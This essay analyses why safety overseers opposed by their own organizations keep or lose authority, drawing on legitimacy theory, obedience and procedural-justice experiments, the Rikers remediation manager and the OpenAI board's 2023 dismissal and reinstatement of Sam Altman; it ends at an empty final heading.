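# Legitimacy of safety-motivated overseers who lack the support of the organization they oversee

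## What an overseer's authority rests on when those overseen disagree

An overseer is a person or body with a duty to supervise an organization and some power over it. Some overseers are part of the organization, such as a board of directors, and others are outside it, such as a regulator. Many have the job of protecting something that staff and customers may consider less important than the overseer does, such as the safety of prisoners or the public. Sooner or later, the people who must carry out such an overseer's orders reject one.

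Overseers opposed by those they oversee sometimes lose their positions and sometimes keep them. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its lawful power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back and replace most of the board. In early 2026 a federal judge gave a court-appointed manager, Nicholas Deml, control over much of New York City's jail system. By June the correction officers' union was asking the judge to "reassess" Deml's choice of lead investigator into abuse by officers (Kaye, *Correction officers' union challenges key hire by Rikers remediation manager*). Deml was still in place in October, with "broad authority" to carry out reforms (Kost, 2026, *Mamdani names re-entry specialist as chair of Rikers oversight board*). Both the OpenAI board and Deml had legal authority, so legal power alone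 cannot explain why Deml kept his position when most of the directors lost theirs.

### Legal power, belief and entitlement

An overseer has legal power when a court would recognize their right to give an order. That right comes from a document such as a charter, a statute, or a judge's ruling. Legitimacy is different from legal power and has two senses. In the descriptive sense, an overseer is legitimate when people believe the overseer is entitled to their obedience. In the normative sense, an overseer is legitimate when they really are entitled to it, whatever anyone believes. *Critical responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, opens with the same distinction, asking why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should.

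An overseer can have any of these without the others. Staff may regard a lawful board as meddlers, and may follow a founder who has no formal right to decide anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), many philosophers use "de facto authority" for a body that claims the right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence to be effective, whether or not it holds that right. The political theorist David Beetham, whom the Encyclopedia quotes, thought the purely descriptive sense of legitimacy too thin. In his view, power over people is legitimate when "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs", which requires more than their approval. An unpopular overseer may therefore still be legitimate in Beetham's sense, because employees who hate an order may hold beliefs that justify it, for instance if they joined the company because of its safety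 mission.

The descriptive sense goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), Weber defined power as the chance of getting one's way despite resistance, on whatever basis. He used a separate term, "imperative control", for the chance that a particular group will obey a particular command. By that definition, a board with the right to dismiss an executive controls the company only when the people who run the payroll, the computers and the customer accounts act on the dismissal. Weber thought that habit, self-interest and personal loyalty, even combined, could not reliably sustain such control, and that it normally also needs a belief in legitimacy.

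Weber found three grounds for that belief:

- Tradition: workers obey the head of a family firm because that family has always run it.
- Charisma, meaning devotion to one person's exceptional gifts: employees follow a founder whose earlier bets came off.
- Legal rules: an airline keeps a plane on the ground because the inspector's office carries that power, whoever happens to hold the office.

A safety overseer nearly always relies on legal authority, while an executive who opposes the overseer may have charisma as well as legal authority. Weber observed that a leader's charisma tends to fade after prolonged failure, especially when followers stop benefiting. If he is right, an overseer will find it hardest to act against an admired chief executive during a run of success.

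In Weber's scheme, authority can remain legitimate when the people under it disagree with its commands. Weber used "obey" to mean acting on a command because of the formal obligation to do so, whatever one thinks of its content. An officer who follows a new rule despite thinking it foolish is the normal case of legal authority.

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, sorted the legitimacy of organizations into three forms according to why an audience approves of them. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when employees support a board that protects the value of their shares. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that something is right, as when surgeons accept a safety committee because they think patients deserve one. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity, and Reinecke and Bommel, in *Moral multiplexity*, trace it to assumptions so taken for granted that people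 hardly notice them. Few passengers, for example, ask why a pilot needs a license. An overseer who halts a profitable product has little pragmatic legitimacy, and a new kind of body has little cognitive legitimacy, so an overseer in both positions has to rely mostly on moral legitimacy.

### Barnard and the zone of indifference

In the traditional view of a company, authority runs downward from the owners. According to this theory, as Newport sets it out in *Authority Revisited*, owners hold authority through private property, which depends on law and ultimately on the will of the people. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company for two decades, argued the reverse in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). His central claim, quoted in Walsh and Brady's *Chester Barnard revisited*, is that whether an order has authority "lies with the person to whom it is addressed".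 Barnard had noticed that people often disobey orders, even in the best organizations, and that this draws little comment.

Barnard still had to explain why organizations mostly function. Part of his answer was the informal organization, the relationships outside the official chart that secure people's assent. The other part was the "zone of indifference", the range of orders that staff carry out without asking whether they agree. A request to use a new expense form falls inside this zone for almost everyone, but an order to abandon a project after three years' work probably does not.

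Barnard also wrote that when an order seems to its recipients to contradict the organization's main purpose, the executive usually has to show them that the conflict is an illusion. Otherwise they are likely to carry it out badly or not at all. He added that people learn the purpose largely from "prior habitual practice". So if employees have spent every working day building and selling a product, a safety overseer's order to stop selling it will look to them like a betrayal of the purpose, even if the charter puts safety first and the overseer is right about what it requires.

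Barnard pointed out that employees, unlike soldiers and citizens, can also reject all of an employer's authority by quitting. One resignation seldom matters, but it is different when enough staff, customers or investors credibly threaten to leave unless a decision is reversed. This can be called an exit threat, and an overseer cannot counter it directly with legal power.

Barnard's claim is probably too strong. Weber had already noted that people sometimes submit out of weakness, because they have no acceptable alternative, or fake their loyalty for advantage. People can obey orders for these reasons for a long time. Barnard himself regretted something else about his book. In interviews in 1961 he said "the great weakness" was that it dwelt on authority and neglected responsibility, by which he meant the moral commitment that makes people keep their word when nothing binds them. *Barnard's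 Regret* builds on this by replacing self-interested indifference with "ethical acceptance". The revised idea suits safety disputes better, because hardly anyone in them is indifferent. Staff who obey an order to halt their own work need a reason to think the order is right, or at least binding.

### Thinking an order right and thinking it binding

In 1975, the sociologists Sanford Dornbusch and W. Richard Scott built a theory on the difference between these two reasons. An order has propriety for a person who privately thinks it is right. It has validity when people consider it binding on the group, whatever they privately think of it. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of support for validity. Authorization is support from above (managers, governments, laws or recognized experts), and endorsement is support from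 peers and subordinates.

In the New York jails, Deml lost the union's endorsement on one decision but kept full authorization. When the judge chose Deml in January 2026, the union's president, Benny Boscio, looked forward to working together, the New York Daily News (2026) reported. Five months later the union called the hiring of the investigator "regressive". It disputed the choice but treated the court as the place to get it changed, sending its protest to the judge who had given Deml the power.

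OpenAI's directors, by contrast, got their authorization from the nonprofit's own rules. They were at the top of the structure, so there was no controlling owner or supervising judge to repeat the order when staff balked. The opposite mismatch also occurs when an engineer agrees that a product is dangerous but thinks the safety officer has no right to stop it. For that engineer, the order has propriety but lacks validity.

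Thaler and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which the validity of a practice in a hierarchical work organization directly reduced attempts to organize against it. In their own two survey experiments, 1,866 participants in Germany judged organizations running a public consultation or a COVID-19 testing and vaccination site, after reading whether authorities and ordinary people supported them. Support from ordinary people (endorsement) moved opinions more than support from authorities (authorization). Approval from authorities made no discernible difference when combined with other signals, but criticism from authorities outweighed even strong endorsement. The best predictor of participants' opinions was whether the organization seemed to be the right type of body, public or private, for the job. Participants were judging unfamiliar organizations they didn't work for, so the results apply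 only loosely to workplaces. They do suggest that official approval wins overseers less goodwill than they may expect, and that an unfamiliar type of overseer starts at a disadvantage.

### What an unpopular safety order can draw on

An overseer without the organization's endorsement needs another basis for authority. The obvious first source is a legal mandate, which is strongest when someone is ready to enforce it. The organization's stated purpose is another, though Barnard warned that staff may have learned a different purpose from daily practice. Expertise can also authorize an overseer by itself. It works best where the overseer knows things the staff do not, which is difficult to achieve in a laboratory full of specialists.

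Fair procedure may support an overseer's authority even among people who dislike the result. Procedural justice is the usual term for the perceived fairness of how someone made a decision, as distinct from whether the outcome is welcome. The judge in the New York case, for example, circulated a draft of the manager's powers, took written objections from the city and from the prisoners' lawyers, changed some provisions and gave reasons for refusing to change others.

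Outside allies, such as courts, governments, investors and the press, can impose consequences for resistance or speak in the overseer's support. The remaining source of authority is later results, which can win over people whom no argument would persuade. But results arrive late, and in safety they are often hard to see, since a successful precaution prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed. An overseer who counts on being proved right needs some other support in the meantime.

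### Four kinds of overseer

The type of post partly determines how much of this support an overseer can expect. A trustee board holds power for a purpose or for absent beneficiaries and answers to neither investors nor staff. A court appoints a receiver to take over management powers from an institution's leaders. A monitor is an outsider who inspects and reports, usually without power to give orders. A regulator is a public body that sets and enforces rules for organizations it does not run. The last column of the table gives the override path, the formal route by which others can remove the overseer or cancel its powers. The entries describe the usual arrangement, but individual charters and statutes depart from it.

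| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it can order | Override path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee board | Often the sitting members, under a charter | Hiring and dismissal of the chief executive; major decisions | The board itself; in some cases a court or public official |
| Receiver | A court | Most things the replaced managers could order | The appointing court, or a higher court on appeal |
| Monitor | A court or agency, often under a settlement | Usually nothing; it inspects and reports | The court or agency, or the end of the settlement |
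| Regulator | Government, under a statute | Compliance with standards; often fines or a halt to operations | Government, legislature or courts |

Deml's post is in substance a receiver's, though its title is "remediation manager" and the judge, Laura Taylor Swain, had declined to appoint a receiver with "sweeping powers", as Law360 reported. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum Order Concerning Revision of Proposed Remediation Manager Appointment Order* (2025) sets out the terms. The manager answers only to the court. Within the areas where the city had defied earlier orders, the manager can rewrite policy, hire, dismiss, discipline and deploy staff, and direct but not dismiss the jail commissioner. If a law or a contract stands in the way, the manager can ask the court to override it. Only the court can end the role early, after hearing the parties.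 The manager also has a staff that includes a lawyer, a data analyst and a senior director of investigations, according to Remediation Management Team's *The Remediation Action Plan* (2026). Weber would have thought such a staff important, since anyone who commands large numbers of people normally needs a dependable group to carry out the commands. Trustee boards often have no such group and must work through the managers they supervise.

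The same jails have a monitor, Steve Martin, whose recourse against obstruction is to tell the judge. *NYC jail reform seemed on track* (Kost, 2026) reports that he did so in September 2026, accusing the correction department of "actively engaging in efforts to evade transparency". A monitor's reports can still have legal consequences. Under the court's terms, the manager's authority in a given area normally ends 60 days after Martin has rated the department substantially compliant there for two consecutive reporting periods. The city's Board of Correction, whose chair the mayor names, is closer to a regulator because it sets and enforces minimum standards for the jails. Critics have faulted it for failing to rein in the department.

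### Three tests of whether an action lasts

An overseer's action can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to ask separately whether staff carried out the order, whether the overseer stayed in office, and whether the effect lasted after the overseer left. Staying in office is weak evidence of success, because an overseer can keep a post for years by never ordering anything that people mind. An overseer who loses the post may still have succeeded if the change survives.

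The last test is often the hardest to pass. Sarena Townsend, the investigator whose return the officers' union opposed, had held a similar post in the jails until a new commissioner dismissed her in 2022. Kaye recounts Martin's finding that from that summer the quality of investigations declined, staff closed more cases without action, and some had come under open or implied pressure to be lenient. Swain's terms for Deml are meant to guard against a repeat. The city regains authority one area at a time, after sustained compliance. If standards slip, the court can hand an area back to the manager, but only during the manager's tenure.

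## Experiments on obedience to authorities people disagree with

People who obey an overseer they disagree with may do so only to keep their pay or avoid punishment. To find out whether legitimacy has an effect of its own, researchers need a setting in which people would gain by challenging an arrangement and risk little by trying. Around 1980, sociologists at Stanford University, including Morris Zelditch and Henry Walker, designed such a setting and used it in a series of experiments.

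### A network that favors one member

In the standard version, each participant sat alone in a room and belonged to a team of five that had ten puzzles to solve. Every member held part of the information and had to get the rest by exchanging written notes. The team was arranged as a "wheel", in which the four members on the rim could write only to the member at the hub, who was secretly working for the researchers. After a practice puzzle, the experimenter announced a bonus for the first correct answer to each puzzle. The member at the hub always won the bonus because they received everyone's information first.

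Any participant could propose opening more channels for a small fee, and the channels would open if a majority agreed. The researchers counted how many participants did so. Because the rules allowed proposals, making one was a milder act than disobeying an order.

Walker, Thomas and Zelditch studied 78 students this way in *Legitimation, Endorsement and Compliance* (1982), a forerunner of their 1986 article *Legitimation, Endorsement, and Stability*. A rim member could expect at most $2.50 in ordinary earnings over the ten puzzles, while the bonus was worth $1.25 per puzzle. Forty of the students received a false memo reporting that all their teammates highly approved of the network. Of these, 22 tried to change the network, compared with 34 of the 38 who saw no memo. The two groups disliked the bonus about equally.

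Walker and colleagues asked the female students for their opinion of the network again at the end, and estimated from the answers that about 29% of the memo's effect came through the students' own approval of it. They suspected that much of the rest came from fear of teammates' disapproval or from expecting to lose the vote. Expecting to lose has little to do with whether anyone has a right to be obeyed, so this experiment measures legitimacy only roughly.

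Lineweber, Barr-Bryan and Zelditch provided cleaner evidence in *Effects of a Legitimate Authority's Justification of Inequality*. They tried to persuade 20 participants that the bonus was fair by telling them that the hub member was in the top 1% at such puzzles. The experiment partly failed, because the participants still thought the bonus inappropriate, and most agreed that the puzzles were too easy for ability to matter. Yet only 12 of them tried to change the network, compared with 19 of 20 in a group given no justification.

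After rejecting several other explanations, the researchers concluded that the participants held back because they had no publicly acceptable reason for a challenge. They admitted that this argument was "highly inferential". If the researchers were right, the experimenter's word made the bonus valid, in Dornbusch and Scott's sense, even for people who privately thought it wrong.

*Legitimacy and the Support of Revolutionary Coalitions* (Walker, Rogers and colleagues, 1989) includes a comparison from 1983 that bears on the role of penalties. Learning that a powerful figure preferred the existing network delayed or prevented 60% of the change that occurred in a matching group without that information, and learning that a powerful figure could punish challengers delayed or prevented 58%. A statement that changing the network would damage the experiment had the largest effect, at 67%. An explicit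 power to punish seems to have added little, though the groups had only 24 to 31 members each and a powerful person's preference may itself sound like a threat.

### Backing from above and backing from peers

The two main experiments in the 1989 paper tested whether participants would second a teammate's proposal to change the network. One studied authorization in 88 men. The experimenter told half of them that the research required keeping the same network until at least the eighth puzzle. The other studied endorsement in 80 women, who saw fake poll results. Some read that four of the five members preferred the wheel, and others that four preferred an open network in which everyone could write to everyone. In both experiments, only some participants heard about a bonus. The table gives the share who backed the change.

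| What participants learned | Bonus | No bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Men: no special reason to keep the network | 64% | 27% |
| Men: the research required the network to stay | 33% | 15% |
| Women: most teammates preferred an open network | 90% | 55% |
| Women: most teammates preferred the wheel | 75% | 5% |

When the bonus put money at stake, authorization roughly halved support for change, while peer backing reduced it by only a sixth. Without a bonus, peer backing nearly eliminated support. Perhaps people follow their colleagues' opinion less readily when they could lose money by doing so. That would fit the survey experiments by Thaler and colleagues, in which nobody stood to lose money and endorsement counted for more than authorization. But the comparison is rough, because the 1989 experiments differed in the sex of the participants and the size of the bonus, and each percentage comes from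 only 20 to 24 people.

The men who did not approve of the network are the closest match to staff who reject an order. Among them, 10 of 15 backed the change when the experimenter had given no reason against it, compared with 6 of 16 when the experimenter had given one. Authorization therefore seems to reduce support for change even among people who aren't convinced by it, though these numbers are very small.

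Walker and colleagues also asked participants whether they would include the person who had proposed the change in a future team. More than half of the men who answered would leave the proposer out, compared with 3 of 59 women. The researchers thought that authorization, unlike peer backing, might make dissent look like an offense. However, their text and table conflict on whether authorization made the men harsher, so the idea remains untested.

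### When colleagues openly refuse

Nobody in the Stanford experiments saw a colleague rebel in person. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested that situation at Yale University in the early 1960s. In Milgram (1963), an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, using 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. In the baseline version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the last switch.

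In *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure*, Milgram (1965) put each participant beside two actors posing as fellow "teachers". One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210 volts, and the experimenter then told the participant to go on alone. The refusals cut the share of participants who reached the last switch on the shock generator from 65% to 10% (4 of 40), although the experimenter's standing and instructions stayed much the same.

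The actors' refusal may have set a moral example, since the order was to hurt someone. Participants also saw that people who stopped came to no harm. Respected employees who publicly reject a company decision could have both effects, but safety overseers usually order staff to avoid a harm, so staff who defy them are unlikely to feel the same moral relief as Milgram's participants.

Other people's presence could also raise obedience. The highest rate in Milgram's project, 37 of 40 participants, came in a group condition, according to the Dublin Review of Books. Someone else gave the shocks while the participant did a supporting task. Dividing up the work may similarly make it easier for staff to go along with an order, because each person carries out only a small part of it.

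### Fair treatment and obedience to the law

Researchers have also studied whether people obey authorities more readily when those authorities treat them fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, and 804 of them again a year later, about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people who saw the police and courts as legitimate said they broke the law less often, even after he accounted for how likely they thought punishment was. People who felt that officers or judges had treated them fairly also tended to think better of legal authorities, even when the outcome went against them.

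This suggested that fair treatment raises legitimacy, which in turn raises compliance. By 2015 a presidential task force on American policing had adopted the idea. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected that researchers had treated a correlation as a cause. Someone who grows up in a trusting family in a well-run neighborhood may come to respect the police, remember encounters with them as fair and obey the law, without any of these causing the others. The Chicago study followed the same people over time, which helps establish what came first, but it couldn't rule out such shared causes. It also relied on people to report their own offenses.

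Tyler replied in the same volume of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* (2017), arguing that experiments and other causal studies from several fields were enough to justify going ahead with reform. Nagin and Telep (2020) answered in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* that people form their views of the police over a lifetime, from history, culture, community and family, so one or two courteous encounters should not be expected to change those views much. Their objection was not only about a shortage of randomized trials. They still thought fair treatment worthwhile in itself.

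Later experiments support parts of both positions. In *Procedural justice theory*, Posch combined data from a Scottish police trial with online experiments and found causal evidence that fair treatment affects police legitimacy. However, the most informative field trial on the whole chain from fair treatment to legitimacy to behavior found changes in behavior without a change in legitimacy.

Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, randomly divided 28 police officers and 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, into two groups each. Half the officers took a 40-hour course on letting people speak, staying neutral, showing respect and making their motives clear. The others had half a day of training on patrol tactics and data collection. For nine months in each city, those who took the course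 patrolled one group of streets and the others patrolled the second. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the course rode along on 129 shifts.

| Outcome | Trained officers or their streets, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Fair conduct toward citizens | Better, by 0.39 standard deviations |
| Arrests | More than 60% fewer |
| Residents' belief that police harass people | Lower, by 0.47 standard deviations |
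| Recorded crime incidents | 14% lower during the trial |
| Residents' calls to police about crime | No significant difference |
| Residents' view of police legitimacy | No significant difference |

Weisburd and colleagues concluded that their results do not support the full theory that fair treatment increases legitimacy, which in turn increases compliance. If the fall in crime was real, fair conduct may have caused it in some other way. The trial may also have missed a change in legitimacy. Officers without the training still answered emergency calls on the same streets, and trained officers accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time there. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers also had to conduct their final Houston survey by telephone, and only 17% of the sampled households took part. After the trial ended, the drop in crime shrank to 10% and was no longer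 statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the benefit lasted.

Newer evidence strengthens the case that training changes how people in authority behave. Canales (2025), in *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, reports a randomized trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, in which training improved both their views of policing and their behavior in the field. This does not establish that citizens then obey more. A polite hearing can also make a bad order easier to impose, and *The Limits of Procedural Justice* argues that a tactic that wins compliance still needs moral and legal scrutiny.

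### Applying the results to staff who can leave

The Stanford results suggest that an overseer does not have to convince every engineer that halting a product is right. Some engineers may comply because they regard the halt as binding, or because they can't think of a respectable reason to give colleagues for defying it. Saying that change would damage the experiment had a strong effect, which also suggests that an overseer should connect an order to a purpose the staff share.

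But experimenters have an unusual kind of authority. Lineweber and colleagues describe earlier studies in which volunteers added columns of figures for more than five hours, tearing up each sheet when they finished, or ate a dozen unsalted crackers for no apparent reason. They attribute this obedience to the volunteers' respect for science and their assumption that the experimenter knew best. Senior researchers at a technology company are unlikely to assume that a director with less technical knowledge knows best. An appeal to the company's purpose may also backfire if, as Barnard warned, staff have learned a different purpose from their daily work.

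The Stanford participants also couldn't talk freely to one another, so the researchers could control what each participant believed about their teammates' opinions. Employees with a group chat can learn within minutes how many colleagues object, which puts them in a position closer to that of Milgram's participants after the two actors had refused.

In the Stanford experiments, legitimacy protected an existing arrangement. An overseer who halts a product or dismisses a popular executive is trying to change the existing arrangement, so authorization and endorsement of that arrangement may help the people who resist the overseer.

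Fair procedure might matter more inside a company than in police encounters with the public, because employees deal with the same managers every day and have not spent a lifetime forming impressions of a newly appointed overseer. There is little direct evidence for this. Arnold Ventures' *Can Procedural Justice Help Police Boost Morale and Improve Public Trust* describes a randomized trial of fair-procedure training for police supervisors, and calls the use of such methods within departments "relatively untested".

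None of these experiments let participants join a rival employer or threaten to leave together. The Stanford participants could lose only a few dollars in a single session, whereas a company's employees may risk years of work and much of their wealth. Even with authorization, a third of the men who could see the bonus going to someone else backed a change. They would have needed a majority to win the laboratory vote, but a third of a company's specialists could disrupt its work by resigning.

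## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

More than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in November 2023 unless the company reinstated Sam Altman. The directors who had dismissed him gave little explanation at the time. Most of the detail came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. The main participants testified under oath in 2025 and 2026, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard much of their evidence in spring 2026. Nearly all of them had either a financial stake in OpenAI or their own conduct to defend, and their accounts conflict in places.

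### The board and its majority

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment, capped what investors and employees could earn from it, and kept the nonprofit as the parent company. The nonprofit's board, on which no investor had a seat, could therefore dismiss the head of a business that had raised $13 billion. The law firm Foley & Lardner, which analyzed the episode soon afterwards, had little doubt that the board had this power. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's lawyers, told the jury at the Musk trial that it is normal for a nonprofit board to discharge a chief executive who it decides is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

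The board had six members that November. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The independent directors were Helen Toner, an AI researcher; Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and was an early funder of research on AI risk.

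The board had recently shrunk. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March 2023, and Shivon Zilis, who works for Musk's company Neuralink, left the same year. These departures mattered to Sutskever, who testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

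New appointments could have ended that majority, but the directors could not agree on any. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that Altman helped deadlock the board over adding an AI safety expert and generally proposed people from commercial startups. In April 2023, Altman also suggested that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest. Toner thought this was an excuse, and that the real objection was that D'Angelo was supervising the company more closely.

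The four directors who voted to dismiss Altman were not close allies. Sutskever had rarely spoken to Toner or McCauley before that autumn. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported asking her to leave the board.

### The evidence against Altman

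After Sutskever described his concerns about Altman to the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

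Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022, she had given Altman a written list of complaints. She told him that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her so that she would not hear them from others.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sutskever admitted that he had not checked much of what Murati told him. He had written, for example, that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, and that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. He had asked neither Brockman nor the colleague said to be the source of the Y Combinator story. The memo suggested people the board might interview, but he knew of no director who had spoken to them. Asked why he had not done so himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He testified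 that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

The independent directors also drew on their own experiences. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision. The table lists these incidents alongside other evidence, including *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, and testimony reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

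| Altman's conduct, as McCauley confirmed it | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board | Toner testified that Altman contributed to the deadlock |
| Told directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model | Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* |
| Did not disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without the safety board's review | Microsoft ran the test, according to the same summary |
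| Released ChatGPT without telling the board first | Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern", according to Khaleej Times |
| Falsely claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | None beyond McCauley's own testimony |
| Said that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, to skip safety review | Murati testified that the lawyer's account differed |

Murati's testimony supports the last item better than Sutskever's memo did, because she had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel. She found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (The Verge, 2026), and sent the model through the review to be safe. When a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and felt bad about what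 he called "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom.

### Friday to Sunday

*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday and told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only minutes before the public. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company in protest. Their announcement gave no examples and only one reason for dismissing Altman, that he had been "not consistently candid" with them, which had hindered their work.

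Other people then gave conflicting explanations. Sutskever told a staff meeting that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every subject) for the benefit of all humanity. To some employees, this suggested that Altman had been moving too fast. On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication". McCauley testified that directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

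At one meeting, according to Hagey's reporting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit. Sutskever recalled executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, which would go against its mission. He recalled Toner replying that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. A charity whose purpose is safe AI could in principle prefer having no company to having a dangerous one. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but his answer that weekend was "definitely" no. Employees heard Toner's remark as indifference to everything they had built, and they later quoted it against the board.

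Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman and agreed to serve as interim CEO, but by Sunday she was working for his return. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that this was partly up to her. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner added that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own part in the decision. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay despite her criticisms of him, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared "the company completely blowing up". The two accounts are compatible, since the directors seem to have counted on Murati to vouch for their decision while she waited for them to justify it.

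That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, expressed excitement on a call but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks ended very quickly. He had opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner has publicly denied that she arranged the call or that the others favored a merger, as the Marketing AI Institute reported after the transcript came out.

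By Sunday the board was also negotiating with Altman. D'Angelo sought an arrangement the directors could accept, but Altman wrote to Murati that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work". Murati, as interim chief executive, had by then rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew. The directors responded by replacing her. They issued a statement calling their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission", and Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name to it.

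### Shear, Microsoft and the staff letter

The directors chose Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Shear announced that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", but did not say why it had. He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days, keep talking to employees and partners, and reform the management team (Abrams and Williams, 2023, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*). Bloomberg reported that Shear also told people close to the company he would leave unless the board gave him its reasons for the dismissal in writing.

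On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced a new research division under Altman and Brockman, and Nadella offered to hire every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Nadella later testified that he had never demanded Altman's reinstatement, and that Microsoft wanted clarity from the board and made plans to hire Altman and the staff in case it needed to (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Whatever he intended, the offer gave employees a way to leave together. Lightcap estimated in a text exchange with Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their OpenAI equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match the pay of any researcher who joined his company instead.

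The employees who signed the letter threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and resigned. They wrote that the directors were "incapable of overseeing" OpenAI, had given no specific examples to support their allegations, and had negotiated in bad faith. They also objected to "the process" of the dismissal and to the replacement of Murati, whose name was listed first among the signatures.

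Press reports early on Monday put the number of signatures at about 500. By mid-afternoon, Platformer reported that more than 95% of the staff had signed. Abrams and Williams, writing on Tuesday morning, gave a lower figure of about 700, or nearly 90%, and Field puts the eventual total above 750. OpenAI had about 770 employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), so at most a few dozen did not sign.

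Sutskever apologized on Monday and signed the employees' letter too. Asked in his deposition why he had changed his mind, he answered, "Because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." After his reversal, only three of the directors who had voted for the dismissal still defended it.

Employees also had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so for many employees this was a rare chance to cash out. Fortune reported that the sale was "essentially dead" by Tuesday.

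Late that day the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive, replacing Shear, who had held the post for about two days, and the share sale went ahead. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and the new directors promised to commission an independent review.

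### Was it about safety?

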